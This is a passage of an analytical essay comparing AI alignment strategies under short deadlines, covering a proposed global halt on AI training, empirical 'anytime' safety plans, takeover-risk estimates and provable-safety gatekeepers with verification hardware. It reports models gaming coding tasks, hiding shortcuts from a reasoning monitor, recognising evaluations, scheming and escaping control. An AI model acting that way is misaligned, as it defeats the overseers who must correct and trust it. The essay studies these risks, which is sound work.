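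In the example with five agendas, which uses invented numbers, all five fail 77% of the time in a rush and 3% of the time in calm conditions. A halt that guaranteed calm would therefore lower the chance of total failure by 74 percentage points. If there were also a 50% chance that the problem is too hard for present researchers at any speed, the halt would lower the chance of total failure from 89% to 52%. If the chance that it is too hard were 90%, the halt would lower the chance of total failure only from 98% to 90%.

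A halt could still keep people alive in that case, because nobody needs a working alignment method as long as nobody builds superintelligence. But the halt would protect them only while it lasted, and it would have to last until the researchers themselves became more capable.

Soares and Yudkowsky accept this consequence. According to the 2024 update, both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading minds to computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people. This is more pessimistic than the toy model in Soares's 2022 note, in which ordinary researchers succeed if they have 26 years. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, allows that a problem can be too hard for the best scientists, or just too hard for them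 to solve in the time available.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website, argues that people are safer to enhance than machines because they already share basic motives and values. A commenter on the June 2024 newsletter was less sure, since people often have contempt for those they consider less intelligent, and enhanced children might come to resent everyone else. The plan would also take a long time. If it meant selecting or editing embryos, the first enhanced people would need about twenty years to grow up.

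A commenter on the 2024 update was more optimistic, and thought that people might solve alignment, or at least understand it much better, within ten years. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Similarly, physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and progress came quickly once Einstein abandoned it. The commenter wanted more people to work on alignment from unrelated starting points.

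This is a good objection to treating MIRI's failure as proof that nobody can succeed, but it offers less reassurance that someone will succeed before AGI arrives. Einstein's breakthrough came after those decades of work, and other physicists already had many of the key ideas, so what looked sudden may have been the last step in a long sequence. Nobody can schedule such a step, either. The objection supports pursuing some unusual theoretical ideas alongside other work, but not relying on them.

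Claiming that every agenda will fail is also different from claiming that every agenda might. Clara Collier, a critic of the book, insisted on this distinction in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Collier accepted that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high, but thought the book had to show that current techniques will fail and had not done so. Scher and colleagues don't have to show this to justify their treaty, since they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would warrant a halt. But someone who puts the risk at 10% presumably expects some combination of research and luck to work nine times out of ten. That person may well want a halt, but has no reason to think that alignment research is useless without one.

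### What MIRI wants governments to agree

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the computing power used to train AI and research into better methods. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban would cover models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

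Limits on computing power alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the lower limit would produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper limit today. They therefore also want to prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They think verification is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

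Scher and colleagues would end the halt when it was safe to continue. They leave the details open, but suggest conditions such as an alignment research field with years of success and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want governments to prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

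A long halt would probably help some agendas more than others. People could still use existing models, so researchers could keep testing and inspecting them, but they would have no larger new ones to study. Some empirical alignment research might also fall under the restrictions, depending on how inspectors interpreted them. Mathematical work on specifications and verifiers depends less on new models, so it would probably lose the least and gain the most from the extra years.

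Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and that it might fail, for instance if a member state built superintelligence in secret. Their proposal includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. MIRI still supported the plan in May 2026 (*Summary*, 2026). The next month, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) described a halt as the only governance scenario its researchers had studied that did not carry an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. That judgement depends heavily on how hard they think alignment is.

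### The case for many partial measures

The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the book's strategy in a review that Bensinger quotes. He thought a halt extremely unlikely, and possibly harmful if governments implemented it badly. If the leading developers alone stopped, others would catch up, and the race might resume with more competitors before anyone had solved alignment. Scher and colleagues would agree that a partial halt has this problem, which is why they insist on a global one, but a global halt is harder to negotiate.

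In a comment on Bensinger's post, MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and proposed "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow the period when AI rapidly improves itself. Many of these would be easy wins. MacAskill also worried that people who hear that only a decades-long ban can save them will decide they are doomed and do nothing. One potential donor, who could have doubled the philanthropic money for AI safety, had dismissed the field because it seemed to mean stopping AI.

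MacAskill's main reply to the argument for a halt is to ask how anyone can be so confident that present work will fall short, even with help from AI and some extra time, and that only a global moratorium would meaningfully reduce the risk. Measures that are each too weak alone might still achieve a lot together. If the risk were 20%, for example, and ten measures each removed a tenth of the remaining risk, together they would reduce it to about 7%. This assumes that the measures work independently, but many of them probably need developers or governments to act under the same pressure. Slowing the rapid phase of self-improvement would therefore be especially valuable, since it would give the other measures more time.

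Another commenter asked how such small measures could together delay AGI by decades, or produce one that doesn't kill everyone. If alignment is as hard as Soares and Yudkowsky believe, the measures probably can't. If MacAskill's estimate is closer to the truth, they don't need to delay AGI by decades, and neglecting them while waiting for a treaty could be a serious mistake. The answer therefore depends largely on how hard alignment is, which is also the premise with the least direct evidence.

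The two sides disagree less about policy than about risk. MacAskill said that being able to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable, and he supported government monitoring of computing power. But he also leaned towards thinking that faster development at present was mildly good, partly because society would recognise the danger sooner and have longer to invest in aligning more powerful systems.

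## The view that quick empirical methods can cope with a short deadline

Many safety researchers at AI companies agree with MIRI that powerful AI may arrive before anyone understands how to align it, but they don't conclude that everything depends on a halt. They see the short deadline mainly as a reason to work on methods that developers can apply at any moment, using whatever they have learned by then.

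The case for quick empirical methods is strongest if nobody knows when the deadline will fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in 3, 6, 10 or 20 years. One team needs 12 years to produce a guarantee that would remove 90% of the danger, and its work removes none before then. It helps only if AI arrives in year 20, so on average it removes 22.5% of the danger. A second team removes ten percentage points of the danger each year, up to a maximum of 50%. It removes 30% if AI arrives in year 3 and 50% in each of the other cases, for an average of 45%. This is twice the first team's average, although the second team's best result is far worse.

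If the second team's methods turned out only half as effective, its advantage would disappear. This could easily happen, because researchers develop these methods on today's models but need them to work on more capable ones.

### Three plans made for a deadline

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. They write that some approaches might provide stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, while ad hoc, empirical approaches are ready sooner. They think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, whose safety measures developers could put in place quickly whenever they were needed. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit easily into how developers already train and run models.

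The approach relies on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that AI's general capabilities will not leap far ahead of the inputs that drive them, such as computing power and research effort. They think that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to systems that made all human work obsolete, developers would very likely have missed some major problem. They make no assumption about how long each step will take, and once AI automates research, several steps might fit into a few months. But they need a chance to test their methods at each step, so that they can find mistaken assumptions before the next one. They plan only for the next few steps, covering AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later.

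This seems a sensible response to uncertainty about dates, but it doesn't stop a developer from skipping a safety measure because a rival is close behind. Shah and colleagues themselves warn that competition could start a race to the bottom on safety, and they look to governance and common standards to prevent it.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, considered a tighter deadline in *What's the short timeline plan?*, written around the start of 2025. Hobbhahn imagined a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn's own median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year later. This forecast no longer looks extreme, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude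 was leading by August 2026.

Hobbhahn assumed that, with only two or three years left, alignment researchers would make no major breakthroughs, governments would sign no major treaty, and developers would have to make do with better versions of their existing tools. The plan therefore has two minimum goals. One is to keep the model from being stolen or copying itself elsewhere, because otherwise nobody could be sure that the safety methods were in use. The other is to make sure the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming. Hobbhahn compared this to giving a car brakes without considering seat belts or airbags, and admitted that the plan had "almost no theoretical grounding".

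Hobbhahn also pointed out an inconsistency in the plan. It asks developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, even if that doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes ones five times as expensive. A company that won't accept more than three months' delay might not accept these costs either. Hobbhahn thought a better version would choose measures shown to have different weaknesses. Dung and Mai later tried to provide information on such differences with their table.

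*Putting up Bumpers*, Sam Bowman's essay for Anthropic, goes furthest in accepting that developers won't understand what they are doing. The title refers to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, so that even a bad throw hits some pins. Similarly, the essay proposes that developers train a model as well as they can and then examine it with many different methods. If they found a sign of misalignment, they would look for its probable cause, undo part of the training and try again. They would repeat this until the signs stopped, and keep watching the model once people were using it.

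Bowman hypothesizes that this process will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds and that the resulting model will very likely be aligned. He expects half a dozen or so checks to be enough for AI at around the level of human experts, although no single check is reliable. With this approach, developers largely give up the ability to make confident, principled arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic has already done something like this on a small scale. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was gaming its coding tasks, and the company partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

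A rough calculation shows why this approach is appealing. Suppose that half of all training runs produce an aligned model, that aligned models always pass the checks, and that six independent checks each catch 54% of misaligned models. Together, the checks catch 99% of misaligned models. The developer needs about two attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model has a 1% chance of being misaligned. The developer doesn't need to know why some runs produce aligned models and others don't.

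By the same calculation, if only one run in 100 produces an aligned model, the developer needs about 50 attempts on average, and the model that finally passes is about as likely to be misaligned as aligned. A long series of failures should therefore make developers suspicious of the eventual success. The risk would be higher in practice, because developers change the training in response to what the checks find and might gradually select for models that evade them. Anthropic's essay acknowledges this problem. Bowman thinks developers might safely repeat the process thousands of times with excellent versions of all the checks, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three checks.

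Bowman's plan saves the years that a theory of alignment might take, but it still requires time for repeated repairs. Each round might mean discarding much of an expensive training run, and if aligning a model turned out to be very slow, competition and regulation would have to leave developers enough time to do it. Bowman also expects both parts of the hypothesis to start failing once AI is well beyond human level.

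### What extra lead time is worth

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to put numbers on this. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations with progressively less political will behind them:

- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work while AI advances slowly.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety.
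- Plan C: the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- Plan D: a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support from the institution around it.
- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the priority is to create some political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the gap can't be attributed to ten extra years alone, because money, staff and the willingness to act also differ between the plans. Still, the estimates suggest that empirical work is quite vulnerable to haste. Such work also seems worth doing under bad conditions, since Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D and on the people inside AI companies who could improve them.

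AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) develops similar plans into a detailed scenario. It recommends a Plan A in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt and Eli Lifland are two of its six authors. Lifland compared how the plans might turn out if attempted from early 2029. His comparison is the closest thing to a survey of how success varies with lead time. The estimates below come from Hamamoto's account of it in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), with the chance of avoiding a takeover restated as the chance of a takeover.

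| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of a takeover | Lifland's estimate of takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% |
| B: sabotage of Chinese AI to widen the American lead | about 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead | about 1.1 years | 60% |
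| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% |

Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds little more than a month of delay but lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. Moving from Plan C to Plan A adds almost five years and lowers the risk by another 32 points. The first reduction is large for so short a delay, and the extra month probably explains only part of it, since a company willing to slow down at all would presumably also put more effort into safety.

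Effort and time are just as hard to separate at the other end of the table. Safety researchers put in 200 researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A, which also devotes 200,000 times as much computing power to safety. Lifland was "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but was confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

The project's members also disagree widely about the risk under the same plan. According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt puts the takeover risk under Plan C at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, and Thomas Larsen, who led work on the scenario, put it at about 70%. For Plan D, Greenblatt estimates 45% and Kokotajlo 90%. The estimates for the two plans may rest on slightly different assumptions, but if they are comparable, both men think the modest slowdown of a few months lowers the risk by 20 to 25 points. They disagree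 much more about how high the risk is with or without the slowdown. Among people who expect a short deadline, those who accept Greenblatt's estimates can therefore reasonably think that quick methods will probably cope, while those who accept Kokotajlo's can't.

(Greenblatt's 7% for Plan A in 2025 is also much lower than the 19% to 30% that members of the project later gave for their own version. The later figures may be higher because they allow for governments carrying out the plan badly.)

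Greenblatt and Larsen also wrote a roadmap, which they call a very rough draft, for a responsible company in the position of Plan C, with a lead of 1 to 12 months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that they advise the company to continue until its AI is capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, and then to pause for most of its remaining lead. A month of pause is more useful at that point because the AI can speed up safety research and researchers can study more powerful systems. This timing makes sense only if the company can get that far without too much danger, and the roadmap allows for an earlier pause if it can't.

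Even if the company uses its lead this carefully, Greenblatt and Larsen consider a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome", and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably. So although they recommend quick methods as the best use of a few months, they don't claim that a few months will be enough.

In a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that three months is much too short to solve alignment. An AI that realised it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer had to. Developers would then lack fast, reliable feedback about the failures that matter most, and fast feedback is the main advantage of trial and error. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training with a different design, and that these delays will add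 up. Safety measures could also take time, for example by making a training run longer. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone could finish in a decade, and even under Plan A he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn set different standards for success. Hobbhahn wants the first very useful AI researchers to be trustworthy enough to work on the rest of the problem, and doesn't claim that three months would be enough to align superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a slower version of the same idea. Plan A would pause AI progress for about ten years at the level of top human experts, when today's imperfect alignment techniques might still more or less work and strict security would guard against their failures. In the best case, researchers would use those years to replace current AI with a more mathematical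 kind that they could prove to be aligned.

### How many conditions have to hold

Michael Dickens objects that plans like Google's need too many things to go right. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) calls Google's the best plan from any leading AI company, but lists eight conditions that it depends on:

- AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace.
- There is enough time to devise safety measures once stronger capabilities appear.
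- Somebody can work out which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests can reveal dangerous capabilities where they exist.
- Google can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or spot its misalignment easily, or use it safely without aligning it.
- Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable.
- An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to human survival.
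- AI that falls short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

If the eight conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be 43%. At 95% each, it would be 66%. But the conditions are probably related. Steady progress, for instance, would make it easier both to judge which capabilities are dangerous and to prepare for them. If the conditions tend to hold together, the plan's chances are better than these figures, though a sudden jump in capabilities could then make several of them fail at once.

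Dickens also goes too far in arguing that the whole plan fails if any one condition does. Shah and colleagues have a second line of defence to limit the harm if a model is misaligned. Dickens acknowledges this, and notes that the condition on aligning the research AI already offers three ways to succeed. He wants many more such alternatives, so that each part of a plan can work even if the assumptions behind the others are false. He also wants companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and governments to require separate plans for different speeds of AI progress. This seems right, and it would take very little time.

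Only two of the eight conditions are directly about haste: whether developers will have time to devise safety measures, and whether Google will give alignment enough computing power while competing with other companies. Haste could also make the testing worse. But an AI useful enough to solve alignment might be dangerous whether it arrived in 2028 or 2048.

### Signs of weakness in 2026

All of these plans depend on developers being able to see what is wrong with a model and correct it. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that both are becoming harder.

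In October 2026 Google described an accident during one of its training runs, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The company meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. This made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while those it discussed openly fell by 61%, which might have looked like a success.

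Shah and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Google therefore knew of the hazard well before it ran into it by accident. A company in a hurry will probably make more mistakes like this and catch fewer of them, but that doesn't show that haste caused this one. If a slower programme had made the same mistake, the model would presumably have responded to the penalty in the same way. Google also noticed the problem and could measure it, which counts in favour of empirical methods.

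The UK AI Security Institute reported a different difficulty in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model behave better, and a model that was just as suspicious during real work might behave the same way there as in tests. The greater danger is a model that can distinguish tests from real work. Bowman's plan partly relied on a misaligned model finding it difficult to distinguish real opportunities to do harm from many artificial ones.

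In the earlier calculation, a model that passed all six checks had a 1% chance of being misaligned. If 5% of misaligned models can recognise tests well enough to pass all six, that chance rises to almost 6%, and adding more checks of the same kind would barely reduce it. The ability to recognise tests is a shared cause of failure for the checks, just as a rush can be for research agendas. Methods that examine a model's internal workings may be less vulnerable because they don't depend only on its behaviour.

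Slower development would postpone this problem but probably not prevent it, since models are likely to get better at recognising tests as they become more capable. Extra time would still help if researchers used it to build more realistic tests for each new generation of models.

Correcting a model may be difficult even when developers know what is wrong. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a problem for Bowman's plan, which assumes that existing training methods can adequately align early AGI, at least under ideal conditions. If a repair works only in situations like the one where the warning sign appeared, developers may need many more rounds of repair, or may stop while the problem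 remains in situations they never tested. Lindsey's "often" implies that some repairs do carry over. Haste doesn't cause poor generalisation, but it makes a company more likely to release a model before discovering that a repair was too narrow.

Haste matters to all three problems because it leaves less time for each step in capability. Suppose every new generation of models brings failures that take a team six months to find and repair. If a new generation appears once a year, the team has six months to spare, but if one appears every three months, the team falls another year behind every year. More staff and help from AI could speed up some of the work. But if Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, as METR's estimates suggest, safety work would have to double its pace to keep up.

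The six months per repair might also grow as models hide more of their reasoning, recognise more tests and need broader repairs. An empirical agenda could fall behind even on a long timeline if that time grew quickly enough. A developer with only a few months of lead might manage if repairs stayed quick because failures remained visible and the repairs carried over to new situations.

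## The view that provable safety is worth building despite a short deadline

A proof that a plan stays within safe limits holds whatever the model that wrote the plan intended, so the model's ability to recognise tests matters much less for a proof than it does for testing. Some researchers therefore think guarantees are worth building even though quicker methods will be ready first.

The fullest defence of this view is Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann, who co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that the approach deserves serious investment alongside other methods, but doesn't claim that it is sure to work or that it would remove every risk from AI. Like Google DeepMind's researchers, Ammann wants an "anytime" approach, but one that includes slow and ambitious work as well as quick fixes.

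### A guarantee for some AI systems

Ammann wants guarantees for AI systems in a middle range of capability. The range starts with systems that can significantly help malicious people cause large-scale harm. It stops short of systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, and so might act in ways that no world model covers. Systems in this range might manipulate the people who talk to them, copy themselves out of the company's computers or do research to improve themselves. Ammann expects today's tests and training methods to be inadequate for them.

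The aim within this band is to contain AI rather than to give it good goals. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, explained in a comment on Ammann's essay how a gatekeeper would do this. The AI can use any reasoning to find a solution, but it must submit each solution with a proof that it meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid.

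Containment is a smaller task than alignment, but a gatekeeper still has to be finished before AI leaves the band. If AI takes two years to pass through the band and a gatekeeper takes five years to build, researchers have to start at least three years before AI enters it. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, so AI may be entering the band now.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that checking many systems against one world model and specification would spread the safety tax over time and weaken the incentive to avoid it. Suppose that modelling a power grid costs £50 million and verifying each controller costs another £1 million, while testing costs £5 million per controller. Verification becomes cheaper overall at the 13th controller. A race might help, since developers who release new models every few months will reach the 13th sooner. But they still have to pay the £50 million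 first, and pay part of it again whenever the grid changes or a more capable AI can do things the modellers never considered.

Partial success could also be valuable. Verified software would make it harder for a person or a rogue AI to break into the computers that run water supplies, power grids or dams, where an attacker could do enormous damage. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its verified components, which included a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

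This changes the comparison between slow and quick research. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a formal team that delivered nothing before year 12 removed 22.5% of the danger on average, against 45% for the empirical team. If the formal team's early products removed 20% of the danger from year 4 onwards, its average would rise to 32.5%. It would still trail the empirical team, but would lead if the empirical methods were only half as effective as hoped.

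### How rivals could check a proof

The boldest argument for provable safety is that proofs could ease the race between AI developers. Companies such as Anthropic might slow down if proofs let them check that their rivals had too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that states ratified several nuclear treaties largely because each could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military purposes.

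Suppose two countries agree that neither will train a model using more than a certain amount of computation. A proof could help in four steps:

1. The countries write the limit as a formal specification and agree on a program for checking proofs. The checker can be as short as a few hundred lines, so each country can inspect it and run its own copy.
2. A developer trains a model and produces a certificate that the training met the specification. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is easy, so the rival doesn't have to trust whoever found it.
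3. If the certificate would give away secrets, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof instead. This cryptographic method shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
4. The rival confirms that the certificate describes the machines that actually did the training.

The last and hardest step is checking that the machine in use is the one in the proof. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them matches, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see the machine at all. Ammann proposes addressing this by combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and specially designed chips.

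*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for ARIA, describes how such chips might work. Each AI chip would share a secure enclosure with a much smaller "guarantee processor", which would monitor the chip. In the example, the guarantee processors in a data centre would count the arithmetic operations in a training run and compare the total with the agreed limit. They would then sign a certificate using secret keys stored in the hardware. The rival could check the signatures without seeing the model, and a forged or altered certificate would fail the check.

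Somebody might try to open the enclosure to steal a key or bypass the guarantee processor. For promises about past training, it is enough that tampering leaves visible traces. But a country could openly break a promise about future training by disconnecting the processor, so for those promises the enclosure would have to permanently disable the AI chip when anyone tampered with it.

The rival also has to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result, although experience with independently written programs suggests that the processors might share some faults.

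Even perfect certificates would cover only the chips that issued them, so a country could train a forbidden model on other chips in a secret data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report from 2025, therefore covers tracking the chip supply chain, managing stocks of older chips and using intelligence agencies to look for violations. Dickson expected that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections. This seems at least partly right, because the hardware would reduce how much inspectors had to see but wouldn't replace them.

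It would also take years to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the processor to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. According to the summit survey, AI could be doing AI research around 2030 to 2032, so the hardware could easily arrive too late. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described the devices as "conceptual".

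Simpler measures could come sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips that show signs of tampering would take one to five years to develop, and rates their feasibility as high. Some processors can already sign a record of the software they run. But Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did not claim that its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and a developer can still run other software without the record. These measures might be good enough for regulation within one country, where a large effort to cheat would be hard to hide. Hostile states would probably need the better hardware, and would have to cooperate on it before they had the trust it was meant to create.

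### Whether the proof is about the right thing

Even a certificate that everyone trusts is only as good as the world model and specification behind it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that the three-part design moves the safety problem without solving it, since someone must still show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, likes formal verification as part of a portfolio but declined an offer to co-write the 2024 paper.

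Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software. The proof did not guarantee a safe landing, or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

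Dickson doubts that modellers can deal with the rest, especially where living things are involved. Predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a human body, which has around 36 trillion cells, for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. It might only guarantee that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be all a safety proof needs. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, which means it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that can't. The list of possible disturbances in the power grid example works this way, because engineers only need to give a range that will contain tomorrow's demand rather than predict it exactly.

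Ammann suggests checking each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone, and nobody has to simulate a body to show this. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro proposes a simpler safeguard, a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof would then have to cover only the machine, and people would remain responsible for the biology.

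A world model can be too broad to be useful. If it allows electricity demand to take any value, the verifier can't certify any controller. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce over-approximations that were both sound and useful, and asked for a demonstration. The objection seems too harsh for a power grid, where engineers already plan for ranges of demand and supply. It is much more convincing for human behaviour, and one commenter asked Ammann how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

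Ammann's essay contains a partial answer. A gatekeeper could demand proof that a solution is the only correct one. A manipulative AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information, so it couldn't hide a message in its choice of words. But many useful questions have no single correct answer, and Ammann accepts that the approach won't produce safe chatbots.

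Another proposal would make verification easier by requiring the verifier to look only a short way ahead. The system has an advanced controller and a simpler, safer backup. Before each step, the verifier checks that the backup could still return the system to safety if it had to take over. In the grid example, where the controller acts every ten seconds, looking two steps ahead means modelling 20 seconds instead of a year. Errors in the world model would still add up over millions of steps, so Ammann also wants a monitor to compare the model's predictions with incoming data and switch to the backup if they diverge.

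Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. That isn't quite fair, since a guarantee always holds relative to a world model, and monitoring checks that model. A formal agenda also depends on empirical work, because engineers have to compare the world model with reality before they rely on it. They may do this badly if they are in a hurry.

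The objection about scope is harder to answer. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates argue that guarantees are feasible in well-understood, closed settings but necessary for powerful general AI. Ammann hopes that many narrow guarantees would together provide broad protection. But they would protect people only where somebody had installed a gatekeeper, and a rival could still sell an unrestricted system that did more. Offering AI only as a tool for answering questions isn't enough either because, as Hatfield-Dodds points out, anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

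Cryptographers have decades of experience with security proofs, and some of it is discouraging. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption, with a security proof. Many cryptographers thought the proof covered even attackers who could get other messages decrypted. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that it did not establish this in general, although other researchers soon found a valid proof for the most widely used version. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi, even though researchers had formally proved that the message exchange at the start of a connection was secure. The proof was valid, but it did not cover when a device installs its encryption key, and the attack made devices reinstall the same key.

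A computer checking every step would probably have found the gap in the OAEP proof. It would not have found the problem with WPA2, because that proof was valid but established too little. Cryptographers work with much clearer definitions than anyone has for harm, so mistakes about what to prove will probably be more common in AI safety. Manufacturers could fix WPA2 with software updates, but there might be no chance to correct a similar mistake about a very powerful AI.

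### How ARIA changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was an attempt to build these tools while AI was advancing quickly. Its original aim, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to build a gatekeeper for at least one narrow task, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. This was meant to help persuade scientists around the world that people could benefit from powerful AI while using it only behind gatekeepers. Governments and developers might then agree to use it only this way until it was safe to lift the restriction.

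Dalrymple hoped to show that this would take less than 15 years and that restricted AI would meanwhile provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. A simple model from game theory explains why both numbers matter. Let *T* be the number of years of restriction, *a* the share of AI's value that people still get during those years, and γ the discount factor by which value shrinks for each year of waiting. The share of AI's total value that survives is then

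γ*ᵀ* + *a* × (1 − γ*ᵀ*)

Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33% a year. With *T* = 10 and *a* = 16.9%, about 66% of the value survives.

To see how this affects a race, suppose that winning with unrestricted AI is worth 1, losing is worth 0.2 and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Also suppose that unrestricted AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, that restricted AI never causes one, and that a player who races always beats one who doesn't. The 0.2, the "never" and the "always" are simplifications. The table gives the average outcome for one of two players.

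| | Rival accepts restrictions | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player accepts restrictions | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Player races | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The player does better by accepting restrictions if the rival accepts them too, and by racing if the rival races. With these numbers, the player should accept restrictions if it thinks the chance that the rival will do the same is above about 56%. A proof that rivals can check might provide that confidence.

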